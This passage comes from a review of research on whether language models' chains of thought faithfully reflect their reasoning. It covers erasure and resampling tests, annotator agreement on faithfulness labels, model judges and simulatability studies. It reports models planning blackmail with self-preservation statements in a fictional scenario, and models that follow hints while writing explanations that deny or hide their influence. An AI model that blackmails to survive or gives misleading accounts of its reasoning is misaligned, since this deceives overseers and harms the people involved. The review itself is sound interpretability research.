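The answer key is the weakest part of the argument because it relies on deletion, which, like other erasure tests, can miss the influence of repeated information. In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and Qwen3's target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. At least half of the readers chose the sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Their choice was counted as wrong even though the target uses that fact. Qwen3 had repeated the fact in the sentence just before the target, so it was still available after the deletion.

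The correct option was "Seattle has 20 sheep." The chain also states this twice, but in this case the deletion did change the target, so even a reader who allowed for repetition could not have worked out the answer.

Deletion also misses influence that passes through other sentences. In a problem about a dance class of 20 students, DeepSeek-R1 calculates that 4 of them take contemporary dance, subtracts to get 16, and later divides the 16 by 4 to find a quarter of them. The calculation of the 4 students was among the wrong options. It led to the 16, but once the 16 is written down, the model can divide it without the earlier calculation. Anyone explaining how the model reached that division would mention the step that the key counts as irrelevant. (Most readers got this question right, by choosing the sentence that announces the calculation.)

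The method can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose that, after the full chain, the model is 51% likely to write "Wait, is that right?" and 49% likely to state the total. If the model always takes the likelier option, a deletion that shifts these figures by two points will change what it writes. Another deletion might cut a sentence's likelihood from 95% to 55%, a far larger effect, and the model would still write that sentence. This problem arises whenever researchers generate one continuation and always take the most probable word. Fixing the settings made the key repeatable but did not solve it.

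Even a real change in the next sentence may not affect the answer. In the glasses problem, the model had already reached $64 when it wrote a question about whether that was right. If it had stated the total immediately instead, the answer would probably have been the same.

The edited chain may also be unlike anything the model would have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that such edits can mislead. They added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern to chains of thought in which models were planning blackmail in a fictional scenario. Handwritten sentences, and sentences taken from other chains, changed the outcome little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. This result bears only indirectly on the readers' test, because Macar and colleagues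 inserted text instead of deleting it. A mathematics solution without "Okay, let's see" is also not very unusual. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, argue more generally that measuring a chain of thought's causal effect alters it.

None of this makes the key wrong for the question readers were asked, which was how deleting one sentence would affect another with everything else unchanged. But failing to predict the effect of a deletion doesn't by itself show that readers misunderstand how the model reached its answer. A reader could understand why Qwen3 multiplied 4 by 20 and still fail to guess which mention of which fact would change the next sentence if deleted.

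### Looking for the sentences that change the answer

Other researchers have measured how a sentence affects the final answer by using many continuations instead of one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt in *Thought Anchors*. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and ten competition-style mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so that the model's answer was in doubt. For each problem, they took one chain that reached the right answer and one that reached a wrong one. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

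To measure a sentence S, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, each time to a final answer. Many of the first hundred continuations began with a sentence that meant much the same as S, which says little about what S contributed. They therefore kept only those that began with something different. The importance of S is then

importance(S) = D(answers with a different sentence in place of S ‖ answers with S)

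where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, as in Matton and colleagues' test on medical questions. The model rewrites everything after S, so the measure includes influence that passes through later sentences, which deletion leaves out.

The most important sentences, the "thought anchors" of the title, tended to set a plan or express a doubt that made the model backtrack. Sentences that carried out calculations or recalled facts mattered less. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. It first calculates that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading zero does not count. Its expected accuracy falls over several sentences. The thirteenth sentence sets out a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the model's chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rises sharply.

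These findings give the readers' test some support. If plans steer a chain of reasoning more than calculations do, readers who look for the sentence with the relevant number will often choose the wrong one. "Let me break this down step by step" is a plan of sorts, but unlike the decision to convert to decimal, it has no content that is clearly relevant to the problem. The findings therefore don't show that filler phrases are important to answers.

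Which sentences seem to matter also depends on the measurement. When Bogdan and colleagues used an older method, interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer at once, calculations seemed most important, and the decision to convert to decimal did not stand out. They also blocked the model's attention to one sentence, so that the model could not use that sentence directly, and measured the effect on each later sentence. This is closer to what Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg did. The results correlated with those from resampling at only 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

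Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But if the methods were used as answer keys for a test of human readers, someone whose answers matched one key perfectly would still score badly on the other. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not fully account for steps the model could reach by several routes, and that blocking attention makes the model process input unlike anything it normally sees.

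In later work, Macar and colleagues found that when they removed a sentence, the model often made the same point further on, so they kept resampling until the point no longer appeared. In the blackmail scenarios, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" usually disappeared for good after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed someone. Removing sentences that laid out the plan had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues did not ask anyone to read these chains, but many people would surely take a stated wish to survive as the motive. Those readers would misjudge what influenced the model's decision, which is a more serious mistake than failing to guess a sentence's wording.

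### How much the text gives away

A low score can mean that people read badly or that the answer is not in the text. The closest later experiment helps distinguish these explanations, though it used model judges instead of people. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) used 50 continuations per step to measure each step's "advantage", which is how much the step changed the model's probability of ending with its original answer. In one chain, two steps both begin with "Alternatively, maybe" and question the model's own work. The first had no effect on the probability, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

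Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it moved the probability by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard in the solutions used for their main test, which were written by a small version of Qwen3. They then asked other models to find these steps from the text. Without special training, the best model scored only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

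They also trained judges on measured examples, which helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that the better judges ranked highest in these solutions, 55% to 60% were consequential, close to the limit set by noise. For solutions that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, against a limit of 72%. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

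People may notice things that these judges do not. But the judges had many labelled examples to learn from, which the 80 graduates did not, and they still missed most of what mattered in correct solutions. The readers therefore probably failed partly because the text lacks information they needed. Training them or asking them to concentrate harder would not supply it.

The same study casts doubt on the choice of problems. Solutions to GSM8K problems contained a consequential step less often than solutions to harder problems, and solutions to problems from the AIME, a demanding US competition, almost always contained at least one. On an easy problem, the model is likely to reach the same answer whatever it writes along the way, so asking which sentence mattered is close to asking about wording alone. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg sensibly chose easy problems so that readers could concentrate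 on the links between steps rather than struggle with the mathematics, but few steps in the resulting chains had much effect on the answer.

A step with no advantage can still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression part by part. If the model would get a certain part right every time, writing that part down does not change its chance of success, even though a different result there might have made the answer wrong. A reader could therefore correctly call the step logically essential and still be wrong by this measure.

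Advantage can also show that a whole chain made little difference to the answer. Du and colleagues asked a model to judge who was in the wrong in 100 personal disputes, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. A consequential step appeared in 58% of the chains without the cue but only 15% of those with it. In the other 85%, even a sentence mentioning the cue changed nothing, because the cue in the prompt had already settled the answer. A reader could correctly notice that a chain acknowledges the cue but wrongly conclude that its reasoning led to the verdict.

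### What agreement among readers was worth

Based on the readers' scores, the paper draws the broad conclusion that models use language in a way foreign to people. Four months later, its three authors and Shauli Ravfogel developed this idea in *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025). *State over Tokens* compares a model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. The words on the board let the person continue the work, but they need not record all of it, and they may mean something to the writer that an onlooker would not guess.

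They give the example of a program that calculates a sequence of numbers, adding 10 to each one when it writes it down and subtracting 10 when it reads it back. An observer would misread every number, but the program would still get the right answer. Text can therefore be useful to a system without meaning what it appears to mean. The example does not show that language models use such codes, and the deletion results can be explained without them. "Okay, let's see" may simply set a chatty, self-questioning style that makes "Wait, is that right?" more likely later on. People who think aloud also write like that, and an observer might learn to expect the pattern.

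The study also does not support the paper's suggestion that expertise would not help. An engineering degree does not give someone experience in deleting sentences from chains of thought, and the researchers did not test interpretability researchers as a group. Someone who had run a few hundred deletions might know that empty phrases often affect the next sentence. Whether specialists can label a whole chain as faithful is a separate question.

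These objections don't affect a narrower result, that agreement among readers did not show they were right. Readers were asked about the same clearly defined kind of dependence that the answer key measured, and they often agreed. But on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that sentence was wrong more often than right. A researcher who had only the readers' votes could easily have taken those questions for the trustworthy half of the data.

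Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, found a similar gap in longer and harder chains. Four of the researchers marked how the steps in 31 solutions were connected, such as whether one step was a premise for another or a check on it. Two of them labelled each solution independently, and Krippendorff's alpha for the connections was 0.92, far higher than in most of the studies of medical answers. Lee and colleagues then had a language model apply the same scheme to more chains, including one model's solutions to AIME problems. They compared the connections with causal dependencies measured by blocking attention. The measured dependencies predicted the connections hardly better than a rule that always picks the nearest earlier steps.

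The annotators were marking how the steps of the argument connect, not guessing at causes, so the mismatch doesn't count against them. It may also come partly from the language model's labels or from the attention method, whose weaknesses Bogdan and colleagues had pointed out. But an alpha of 0.92 is not evidence that the links show what influenced the model, because the labels describe only the argument.

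Labels of that kind are useful when the argument itself matters. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted a single error in some of a model's written solutions and asked 50 people to find it. Participants could do this by checking the text, without knowing what had influenced the model. They preferred solutions laid out as plans or subproblems, but were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step chains. They also reported errors in correct solutions more often when those solutions used the preferred layouts.

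## Annotators labelling chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two experts in language-model reasoning to judge whether a chain of thought reflects the reasoning inside the model, which nobody can observe directly. Lee and colleagues' annotators only had to mark how the steps of an argument connect. The two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject.

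This is the strongest case for expert labels. The annotators knew the field, worked from written definitions and went over the chains in three rounds. If their labels are right, researchers can test other raters and automatic detectors on a large collection of chains whose faithfulness is known.

### Eight signs of unfaithfulness

The questions covered logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Four models, all now old, answered them: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The annotators read the question, the chain of thought and the final answer. They were told to ignore whether the answer was correct, and to accept that a chain with factual or logical errors could still be faithful.

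Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal reasoning cannot be observed, but they assume that unfaithful reasoning often leaves traces in the text, and they list eight such traces.

| Sign | What the annotator sees |
|---|---|
| **Post-hoc reasoning (the answer came first)** | |
| Selective explanation | The chain dwells on the chosen option and neglects the others |
| Missing analysis | The chain barely explains why it rejects the other options |
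| Revised conclusions | Earlier steps change to fit the final answer |
| Unsupported confidence | The chain expresses certainty but gives little evidence |
| **Spurious reasoning (the chain breaks down)** | |
| Skipped steps | The chain jumps to a conclusion |
| Unexplained reversal | The chain drops an earlier claim without giving a reason |
| Weak justification | The steps have little to do with the options |
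| Invalid chain | Most of the steps are incoherent or irrelevant |

Skipped steps were the most common sign, at about a quarter of cases, followed by selective explanation at about a fifth.

The text of a chain of thought can alone give good grounds for suspecting that it is unfaithful. One question asks for the surname of a man called Bernie who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act. The model reasons that the answer must start with "Bernie" and then chooses "Goetz", which does not. The answer is correct, but the model cannot have reached it by following its stated rule. The annotators labelled this chain unfaithful but recorded a different reason, that the model never justified its final choice.

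Most of the signs are weaker evidence than that. A chain that discusses only one option is accurate if the model considered only that option, and a chain with a gap is accurate if the model did jump to its conclusion. In another example, the chain goes through four options in order and picks the second. The annotators labelled it unfaithful with only the explanation "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning", but nothing in the text shows whether the model had chosen before it began to write.

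An invented argument can also show none of the eight signs. For example, a model might follow a professor's hint and then write a complete, orderly argument for the hinted answer.

### Three rounds of labelling

In the first round, the two annotators independently labelled each chain and stated how confident they were. If they thought a chain was unfaithful, they also gave a reason and identified the steps responsible.

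In the second round, they discussed every case where they had disagreed or had low confidence, and settled it by persuasion. They also drew up the eight signs from recurring patterns. In the third round, they checked each other's labels against the new list, revisited the remaining disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

Shen and colleagues describe the kappas of 0.81 to 0.97 as the final agreement, so, like other figures calculated after discussion, they mostly show that the two annotators could settle their differences. Some disagreements must have remained, since none of the kappas is exactly 1. The annotators labelled independently in the first round, but Shen and colleagues do not report a kappa for that round.

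The number of discarded cases is also unclear. Four models answering 378 questions would produce 1,512 chains, but the published counts cover 1,183. Some of the other 329 were presumably unusable outputs, and some may have been chains the experts could not agree on.

### The "coma" example

One published example shows how much a label can depend on the annotator's reading of a sentence. The question is what the word "coma" originally stood for. Two of the options are "Cessation Of Motor Activity", and the third, correct option is that the word did not originally stand for anything.

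The model reasons that "coma" comes from a Greek word meaning "deep sleep" and that its meaning has stayed consistent since English adopted it. It concludes that the word did not stand for "cessation of motor activity" or any other phrase, and gives the correct answer. The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful because they thought it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation.

The reversal is hard to find. A word that English took from Greek is not an abbreviation, so the conclusion follows from the etymology. The annotators may have read "stand for" as "mean". The chain would then contradict itself, because it gives the word a meaning and later denies that it stood for anything. That would make the label understandable, but it would still be a judgment about the paragraph's coherence. The model may have used the etymology to reject the other two options, or it may have recognised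 a popular myth at once and added the etymology afterwards. Changing the etymology in the chain and asking for the answer again would give some evidence of which happened.

The annotators' labels were also related to whether the answer was right, although they were told to ignore this. They called 204 of the 393 chains with wrong answers unfaithful (52%), compared with 185 of the 790 with right answers (23%). The difference may be real, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may invent a justification. But Bolla and colleagues found the opposite on medical questions, where correct answers depended less often than incorrect ones on the concepts the models cited. Both findings could be true, since the two studies used different questions and models. The findings could also differ because the annotators judged the text, while Bolla and colleagues changed the question.

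### Testing detectors against the labels

Shen and colleagues used their labels to score automatic methods for detecting unfaithful chains. Five were counterfactual tests, which changed the chain or the order of the options and treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the chain had not mattered. Two were model judges, Step-Judge, which checked each step for errors, and Faithful-Judge, which judged whether the whole chain was faithful.

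The F1 score combines the share of a method's flagged chains that the annotators labelled unfaithful with the share of all chains labelled unfaithful that the method flagged. A perfect score is 1. The averages below cover all 16 combinations of the four models and four subjects.

| Method | Mean F1 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.32 | 0.10–0.47 |
| Shuffle the answer options | 0.34 | 0.14–0.59 |
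| Remove steps | 0.36 | 0.13–0.67 |
| Paraphrase steps | 0.40 | 0.20–0.52 |
| Force an early answer | 0.41 | 0.11–0.63 |
| Add mistakes | 0.45 | 0.15–0.67 |
| Step-Judge | 0.55 | 0.37–0.72 |
| Faithful-Judge | 0.62 | 0.42–0.79 |

One of the two judges had the best score in 15 of the 16 combinations. The counterfactual tests often scored lower than a method that flagged every chain as unfaithful would have. On the algebra questions, for example, the annotators called 26% of Qwen's chains unfaithful, so flagging every chain would have scored 0.41, but four of the five tests scored below 0.30.

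If the labels are right, the tests are poor detectors. That may well be the case, since the tests share the weaknesses of other erasure tests, such as missing the influence of repeated information. Shen and colleagues argue that the tests work only when they alter a step that matters. The test that adds mistakes did well for the two smaller models (0.67 and 0.59) on algebra, where each step tends to depend on the one before.

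The labels may instead reflect how the text looks. Faithful-Judge was given the same material as the annotators and nearly the same instructions. Its prompt describes post-hoc rationalisation and spurious reasoning, warns of sudden reversals and hidden steps, and offers the same three verdicts (faithful, unfaithful and uncertain). A judge that applies the annotators' criteria to the same evidence should match their labels better than a test that ignores wording, whether or not those criteria relate to the model's internal reasoning. Step-Judge, whose task was less like the annotators', scored lower. Shen and colleagues take this as confirmation that errors and unfaithfulness differ, but the difference in task would explain the lower score equally well.

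Both readings are probably partly true. The tests disagree so much that they cannot all be good detectors, and the labels come from people who saw only the model's text. The scores cannot be used to tell the two readings apart because they are all calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct. A judge scored highest in every combination except Gemini on biomedical questions, where all five counterfactual tests beat both judges. That collection has only 78 questions, so the result may be due to chance.

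Shen and colleagues also conclude that unfaithful chains from stronger models are harder to detect, because detectors often had lower F1 scores on chains from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. But F1 tends to fall when unfaithful chains are rarer, even if the detector is just as good. On the logic questions, Faithful-Judge had a lower F1 for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama (0.71 against 0.78) but a higher kappa (0.59 against 0.46).

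Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their signs correspond to the model's actual decision process, and suggest doing so by inspecting the model's internal activity. A simpler check would be to give the same annotators chains of thought that omit a hint known to have changed the model's answer.

### How agreement changes with the question

Annotators agree without discussion when the question is narrow enough. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied models that reason in text about images. They define "faithfulness" narrowly, as whether the final answer is consistent with the written reasoning. In one example, the chain of thought describes some shelves as closer to the camera, but the model answers that the books are closer.

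Three annotators, chosen at random from a group of eight, independently labelled each of 600 examples. All three gave the same label to 554, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.88. By majority vote, 29% of answers were inconsistent, so a rare label did not distort the figure. Agreement was lowest, at 0.82, when the researchers had started the model's chain with a misleading claim followed by "but", which encouraged the model to change its position partway through.

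*SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) also covers reasoning over images but addresses a broader question. Six annotators scored chains from 0 to 1 for faithfulness (roughly, whether the reasoning was grounded in the picture), and also scored completeness and the correctness of the answer. Two people independently scored each of 198 chains. The correlation between their scores was 0.44 for faithfulness, 0.42 for completeness and 0.67 for correctness.

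These are Spearman correlations, which measure whether two raters put the chains in a similar order. If one annotator always gave half the other's score, the correlation would be 1, although they would disagree about every chain that did not score 0. The 0.44 therefore does not show half the agreement of Zhao and colleagues' 0.88. Sousa and colleagues also deliberately included many borderline chains, which makes agreement harder. The comparison within their study is fairer because the same people rated the same chains on the same kind of scale. They agreed less about faithfulness than about whether the answer was correct, though they could see the right answer when judging correctness.

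Agreement can vary even within a single piece of reasoning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) studied models that plan a car's route. Such a model describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names it and then lists points for the car to drive through. Four people and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each link in this sequence held, for 100 traces. All the figures are Cohen's kappa, averaged over pairs in the first two columns.

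| Link | Two people | Gemini and one person | Gemini and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image to scene description | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Scene to justification | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Justification to manoeuvre | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Manoeuvre to planned path | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Justification to planned path | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

People agreed most when they compared a justification with a manoeuvre from a fixed list, such as "turn left", and least when they compared a free description with an image. One of the four annotators caused most of the disagreement about images. That annotator had a kappa of 0.26 or 0.27 with each of the others, who had kappas of 0.64 to 0.73 with one another, so the average of 0.48 isn't representative of any pair. The paper is inconsistent about the task for the second link. People compare the justification with the written scene in the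 main text, but with the image in the appendix.

Foutter and colleagues could have tested their annotators' accuracy as well as their agreement. They drew the 100 traces from a collection in which about half the traces contained deliberate alterations, such as a justification copied from another trace. They do not report how many of these alterations the annotators caught.

| Study | What people judged | Labels compared | Coefficient | Agreement |
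|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Whether the chain reflects internal reasoning | Two, after discussion | Cohen's kappa | 0.81–0.97 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether the answer matches the chain | Three, independent | Fleiss' kappa | 0.88 |
| Foutter and colleagues | Whether each of five links holds | Four, independent | Mean Cohen's kappa | 0.48–0.69 |
| Sousa and colleagues | How well the reasoning fits the picture | Two, independent | Spearman correlation | 0.44 |

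The hardest and easiest questions have the highest figures in this table, but only the easiest produced high agreement between independent labels.

### What a consistency check leaves out

Raters can easily agree on consistency because they have both things to compare. Consistency is also somewhat useful as a test of faithfulness, since a mismatch shows that the explanation is incomplete.

Consistency between a model's reasoning and its answer is, on its own, weak evidence of faithfulness. In some of Zhao and colleagues' tests, a misleading caption came before the question. When models then answered wrongly, their reasoning was usually consistent with the answer because they had accepted the caption. Some chains presented the caption's description of the scene as what the model had seen. An annotator who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would approve such a chain,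 even though the caption had misled the model.

Foutter and colleagues express the relationship formally. Let R be 1 if a link in the trace holds and 0 if it does not. The trace is consistent if

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅ = 1

so one broken link makes the whole trace inconsistent. They show that, under certain assumptions, a model whose written reasoning really produces its actions will always have F = 1. The reverse does not follow, because a model could write a perfectly consistent trace and choose its action by another route.

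Even the first half of this result depends on the proof's assumption that each step follows sensibly from the one before, which may not hold for real models. A model that really did go from "the road is clear" to "brake hard" would break a link by reporting its reasoning accurately. Shen and colleagues allow for this case in their instructions, which state that flawed reasoning can be faithful. A mismatch between the written decision and the action is therefore better evidence of unfaithfulness than a bad inference earlier in the trace.

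Sousa and colleagues' faithfulness scale measures something different again, since a chain can describe a photograph accurately even if the model guessed the answer from the wording of the question. Their annotators also gave low scores to chains that merely restated the question and asserted the answer. One such chain said that there was a teddy bear to the right of some other bears. It offers no reasoning to assess, so it does not misreport any.

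### Model judges as additional raters

Human labelling is slow and expensive, so all three studies use a model judge for most of it and check the judge's labels against human labels on a sample. Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini's labels to build a critic for training driving models.

Zhao and colleagues' judge, Qwen3-32B, had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority of their annotators. It flagged 167 of the 175 examples that people considered inconsistent and 41 that people considered consistent. For this question, agreement with people is fairly good evidence that the judge is right, because anyone can check people's labels by comparing the chain with the answer.

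For broader questions it is much weaker evidence. Sousa and colleagues report a correlation of 0.49 on faithfulness between their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an individual annotator, slightly above the 0.44 between two annotators. They conclude that the judge performs as well as human agreement allows. But this shows only that the judge behaves like another annotator. A judge with better information could be right more often than the annotators and agree with them less.

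In 56 of the study's 198 chains, the judge gave a low faithfulness score and the annotators a high one. The judge compared each chain with a list of the objects in the picture and their positions, while the annotators looked at the picture. The disputed chains mentioned fewer spatial relations than those the judge scored highly. The annotators found these chains reasonable, but the judge marked them down for not using the listed relations. Neither the judge nor the annotators had evidence of how the model reached its answers.

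Comparing a judge with the majority can also overstate how well it agrees with people, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's label. Foutter and colleagues also excluded tied votes from this comparison, which removed up to 10 of the 100 traces, those on which people were most evenly divided. On the link between scene and justification, they defend Gemini by noting that its kappa with the majority (0.52) is about the same as the kappa between two people (0.53). The comparable figure is Gemini's average kappa with one person, which is 0.39.

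Using a different judge can change the results a good deal. Sousa and colleagues calculate how often each of nine models gives a correct answer with poor reasoning. The rates run from 19% to 58% with Claude as the judge and from 37% to 70% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. For one model, the rate rises from 26% to 59%. The two judges ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.88), so their scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a particular model reasons badly. Sousa and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.84 between the judges' pass or fail verdicts, but that figure probably refers to a different cut-off, since rates this far apart would limit kappa to about 0.6 among the correct answers.

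Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how far automatic labels can diverge even when the cause of an answer is known. He took 10,276 cases, from 12 models and five kinds of hint, in which a hint had changed a model's answer to the hinted one. Two classifiers then labelled whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. One searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passed the chains without a match to a panel of three language models. The other was a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

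The first classifier labelled 82.6% of the chains faithful and the second 69.7%. Their overall kappa was 0.28, ranging from 0.06 for hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion to 0.42 for hints that exposed grading information. Of the 2,034 chains with opinion hints, the first classifier alone labelled 883 faithful, and the second alone labelled 2. The classifiers therefore disagreed mostly because they applied different standards, not because they made random errors. The first accepted a mention of the hint, while the second required the model to treat the hint as a reason.

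Suppose a model changes its answer to D because of a hint that a professor favours D. In its chain of thought, the model mentions the hint, denies that it mattered, and argues for D on other grounds. Human annotators would also need a rule for whether to label such cases faithful or unfaithful, and they could reach a high kappa whichever label the rule assigned.

The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the first classifier and seventh with the second, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. For DeepSeek R1, the two classifiers gave rates of 94.8% and 74.8%, both far above the 39% in Anthropic's hint experiments. Young cautions that those experiments also used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the classifier does not explain the whole gap.

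Young does not claim that either classifier is correct, and recommends reporting a range. From his counts, both classifiers found an acknowledgement of the hint in 63% of the chains, and at least one did in 90%. The remaining 1,069 chains would make good test items for human annotators. An annotator who saw only the text, without the hint, would have to recognise them as unfaithful from signs like the eight that Shen and colleagues list.

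## Predicting what the model will do instead of rating its explanation

Someone who labels a chain of thought as faithful usually has nothing to check the label against. Researchers can avoid this problem by having people read a model's answer and explanation, then predict how the model will answer a changed version of the question. The researchers then ask the model the changed question and check the prediction against its answer. The idea is that someone who knows a model's real reasons should be able to tell which changes will alter its answer. A model is simulatable to the extent that people can predict its outputs in this way.

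### Scoring the predictions

Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is too low. A reader who believes this explanation will predict that the model would approve the same application with a higher income. If the model rejects that one too, the explanation was misleading, even if it sounded sensible.

The reader might have predicted approval anyway, since most people expect a higher income to help, so researchers need a control condition without the explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the reader makes a first prediction after seeing the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, then predicts again after also seeing the explanation. Here are invented results for 100 changed applications.

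| | Right with explanation | Wrong with explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right without explanation** | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| **Wrong without explanation** | 13 | 17 | 30 |
| **Total** | 79 | 21 | 100 |

An accuracy of 79% sounds good, but the reader managed 70% without the explanations, so they added only 9 percentage points. Because a reader who starts at 70% can gain at most 30 points, some researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

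normalised gain = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

The gain is also a net figure, because the explanations corrected 13 predictions but made 4 correct ones wrong. The explanations did not cause the other 17 errors, which were already there.

### Two early studies

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations in this way. They asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict the outputs of small models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people as having a high income or not. Algorithms produced the five kinds of explanation, such as a list of words with weights.

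In one item, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", and the model's verdict changed from positive to negative. One method's explanation gave "bittersweet" as the only condition for the positive verdict, so students could not use it to predict the verdict once that word was gone. After seeing explanations, students made only 7 correct predictions out of 13.

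Hase and Bansal compared how accurately people predicted the model's behavior before and after seeing explanations from each method, grouping the results by subject and then by type of test. Only 2 of the 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant gain, of about 11 and 10 points, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could have missed other useful gains.

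The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" Their ratings did not detectably predict whether they correctly predicted the model's output on the changed input. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This does not rule out a useful relationship, because a gain of 5 points for each step in rating would add up across the scale. The analysis also compared ratings with correct predictions rather than with improvement over the control, so a highly rated explanation could count as a success even if the prediction was easy and the explanation didn't help.

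Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to prose explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is not commonly eaten. A reader would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find.

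People's predictions for factual yes-or-no questions like this one were right about 80% of the time. For a second task, in which the model chose the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people and was right 89% of the time. These figures exclude changed questions for which the explanation implied no answer, which made up over 40% of the changed factual questions. The study also had no control condition, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed.

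Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between these ratings and prediction accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.02. Different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so they argue that noise in the ratings cannot explain the weak result. But the accuracy scores were also noisy, because each was based on only about five or six usable questions. Two equally good explanations could easily score 67% and 100%. The true relationship may be stronger than 0.01, although nothing in the study suggests that it is strong.

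The models in both studies are long out of date, but the studies offer a more durable way to test whether an explanation that people like also tells them something about the model.

### Newer studies with people and models as predictors

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and models as predictors. The 28 human volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often. They read GPT-4's answers to factual questions and predicted its answers to 700 changed versions of those questions. They were told to guess what the "robot" would say, not what was true.

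People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% after they saw explanations, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may have come from seeing the questions a second time, but it shows that feeling you understand a model can be a poor sign of whether you can predict it. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail. In one case, GPT-4's explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that it would call police work dangerous.

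Explanations seemed to help the models far more than people, raising the accuracy of the weaker predictor, GPT-3.5, by about 31 points on average and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose. In one typical condition, GPT-3.5 attempted 44% of the questions without explanations and 77% with them, while its accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 81% to 85%. Scoring each refusal as a coin toss would reduce the gain in that condition from 30 points to 14. On the questions that people also answered, the model predictor agreed with them only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for a human reader.

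Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but they used five models as predictors and no people. They tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all since superseded. Most of the questions described a record from an existing dataset, such as a patient's symptoms or an employee's job, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment. The changed question used another record that differed from the first in at most two features.

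Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction accuracy on average. GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible improvement (the normalised gain). Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Of the five predictors, the two strongest gained only about 5 percentage points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. The two strongest had less room to improve, but they also achieved a smaller share of the possible improvement (just under a quarter, compared with about a third).

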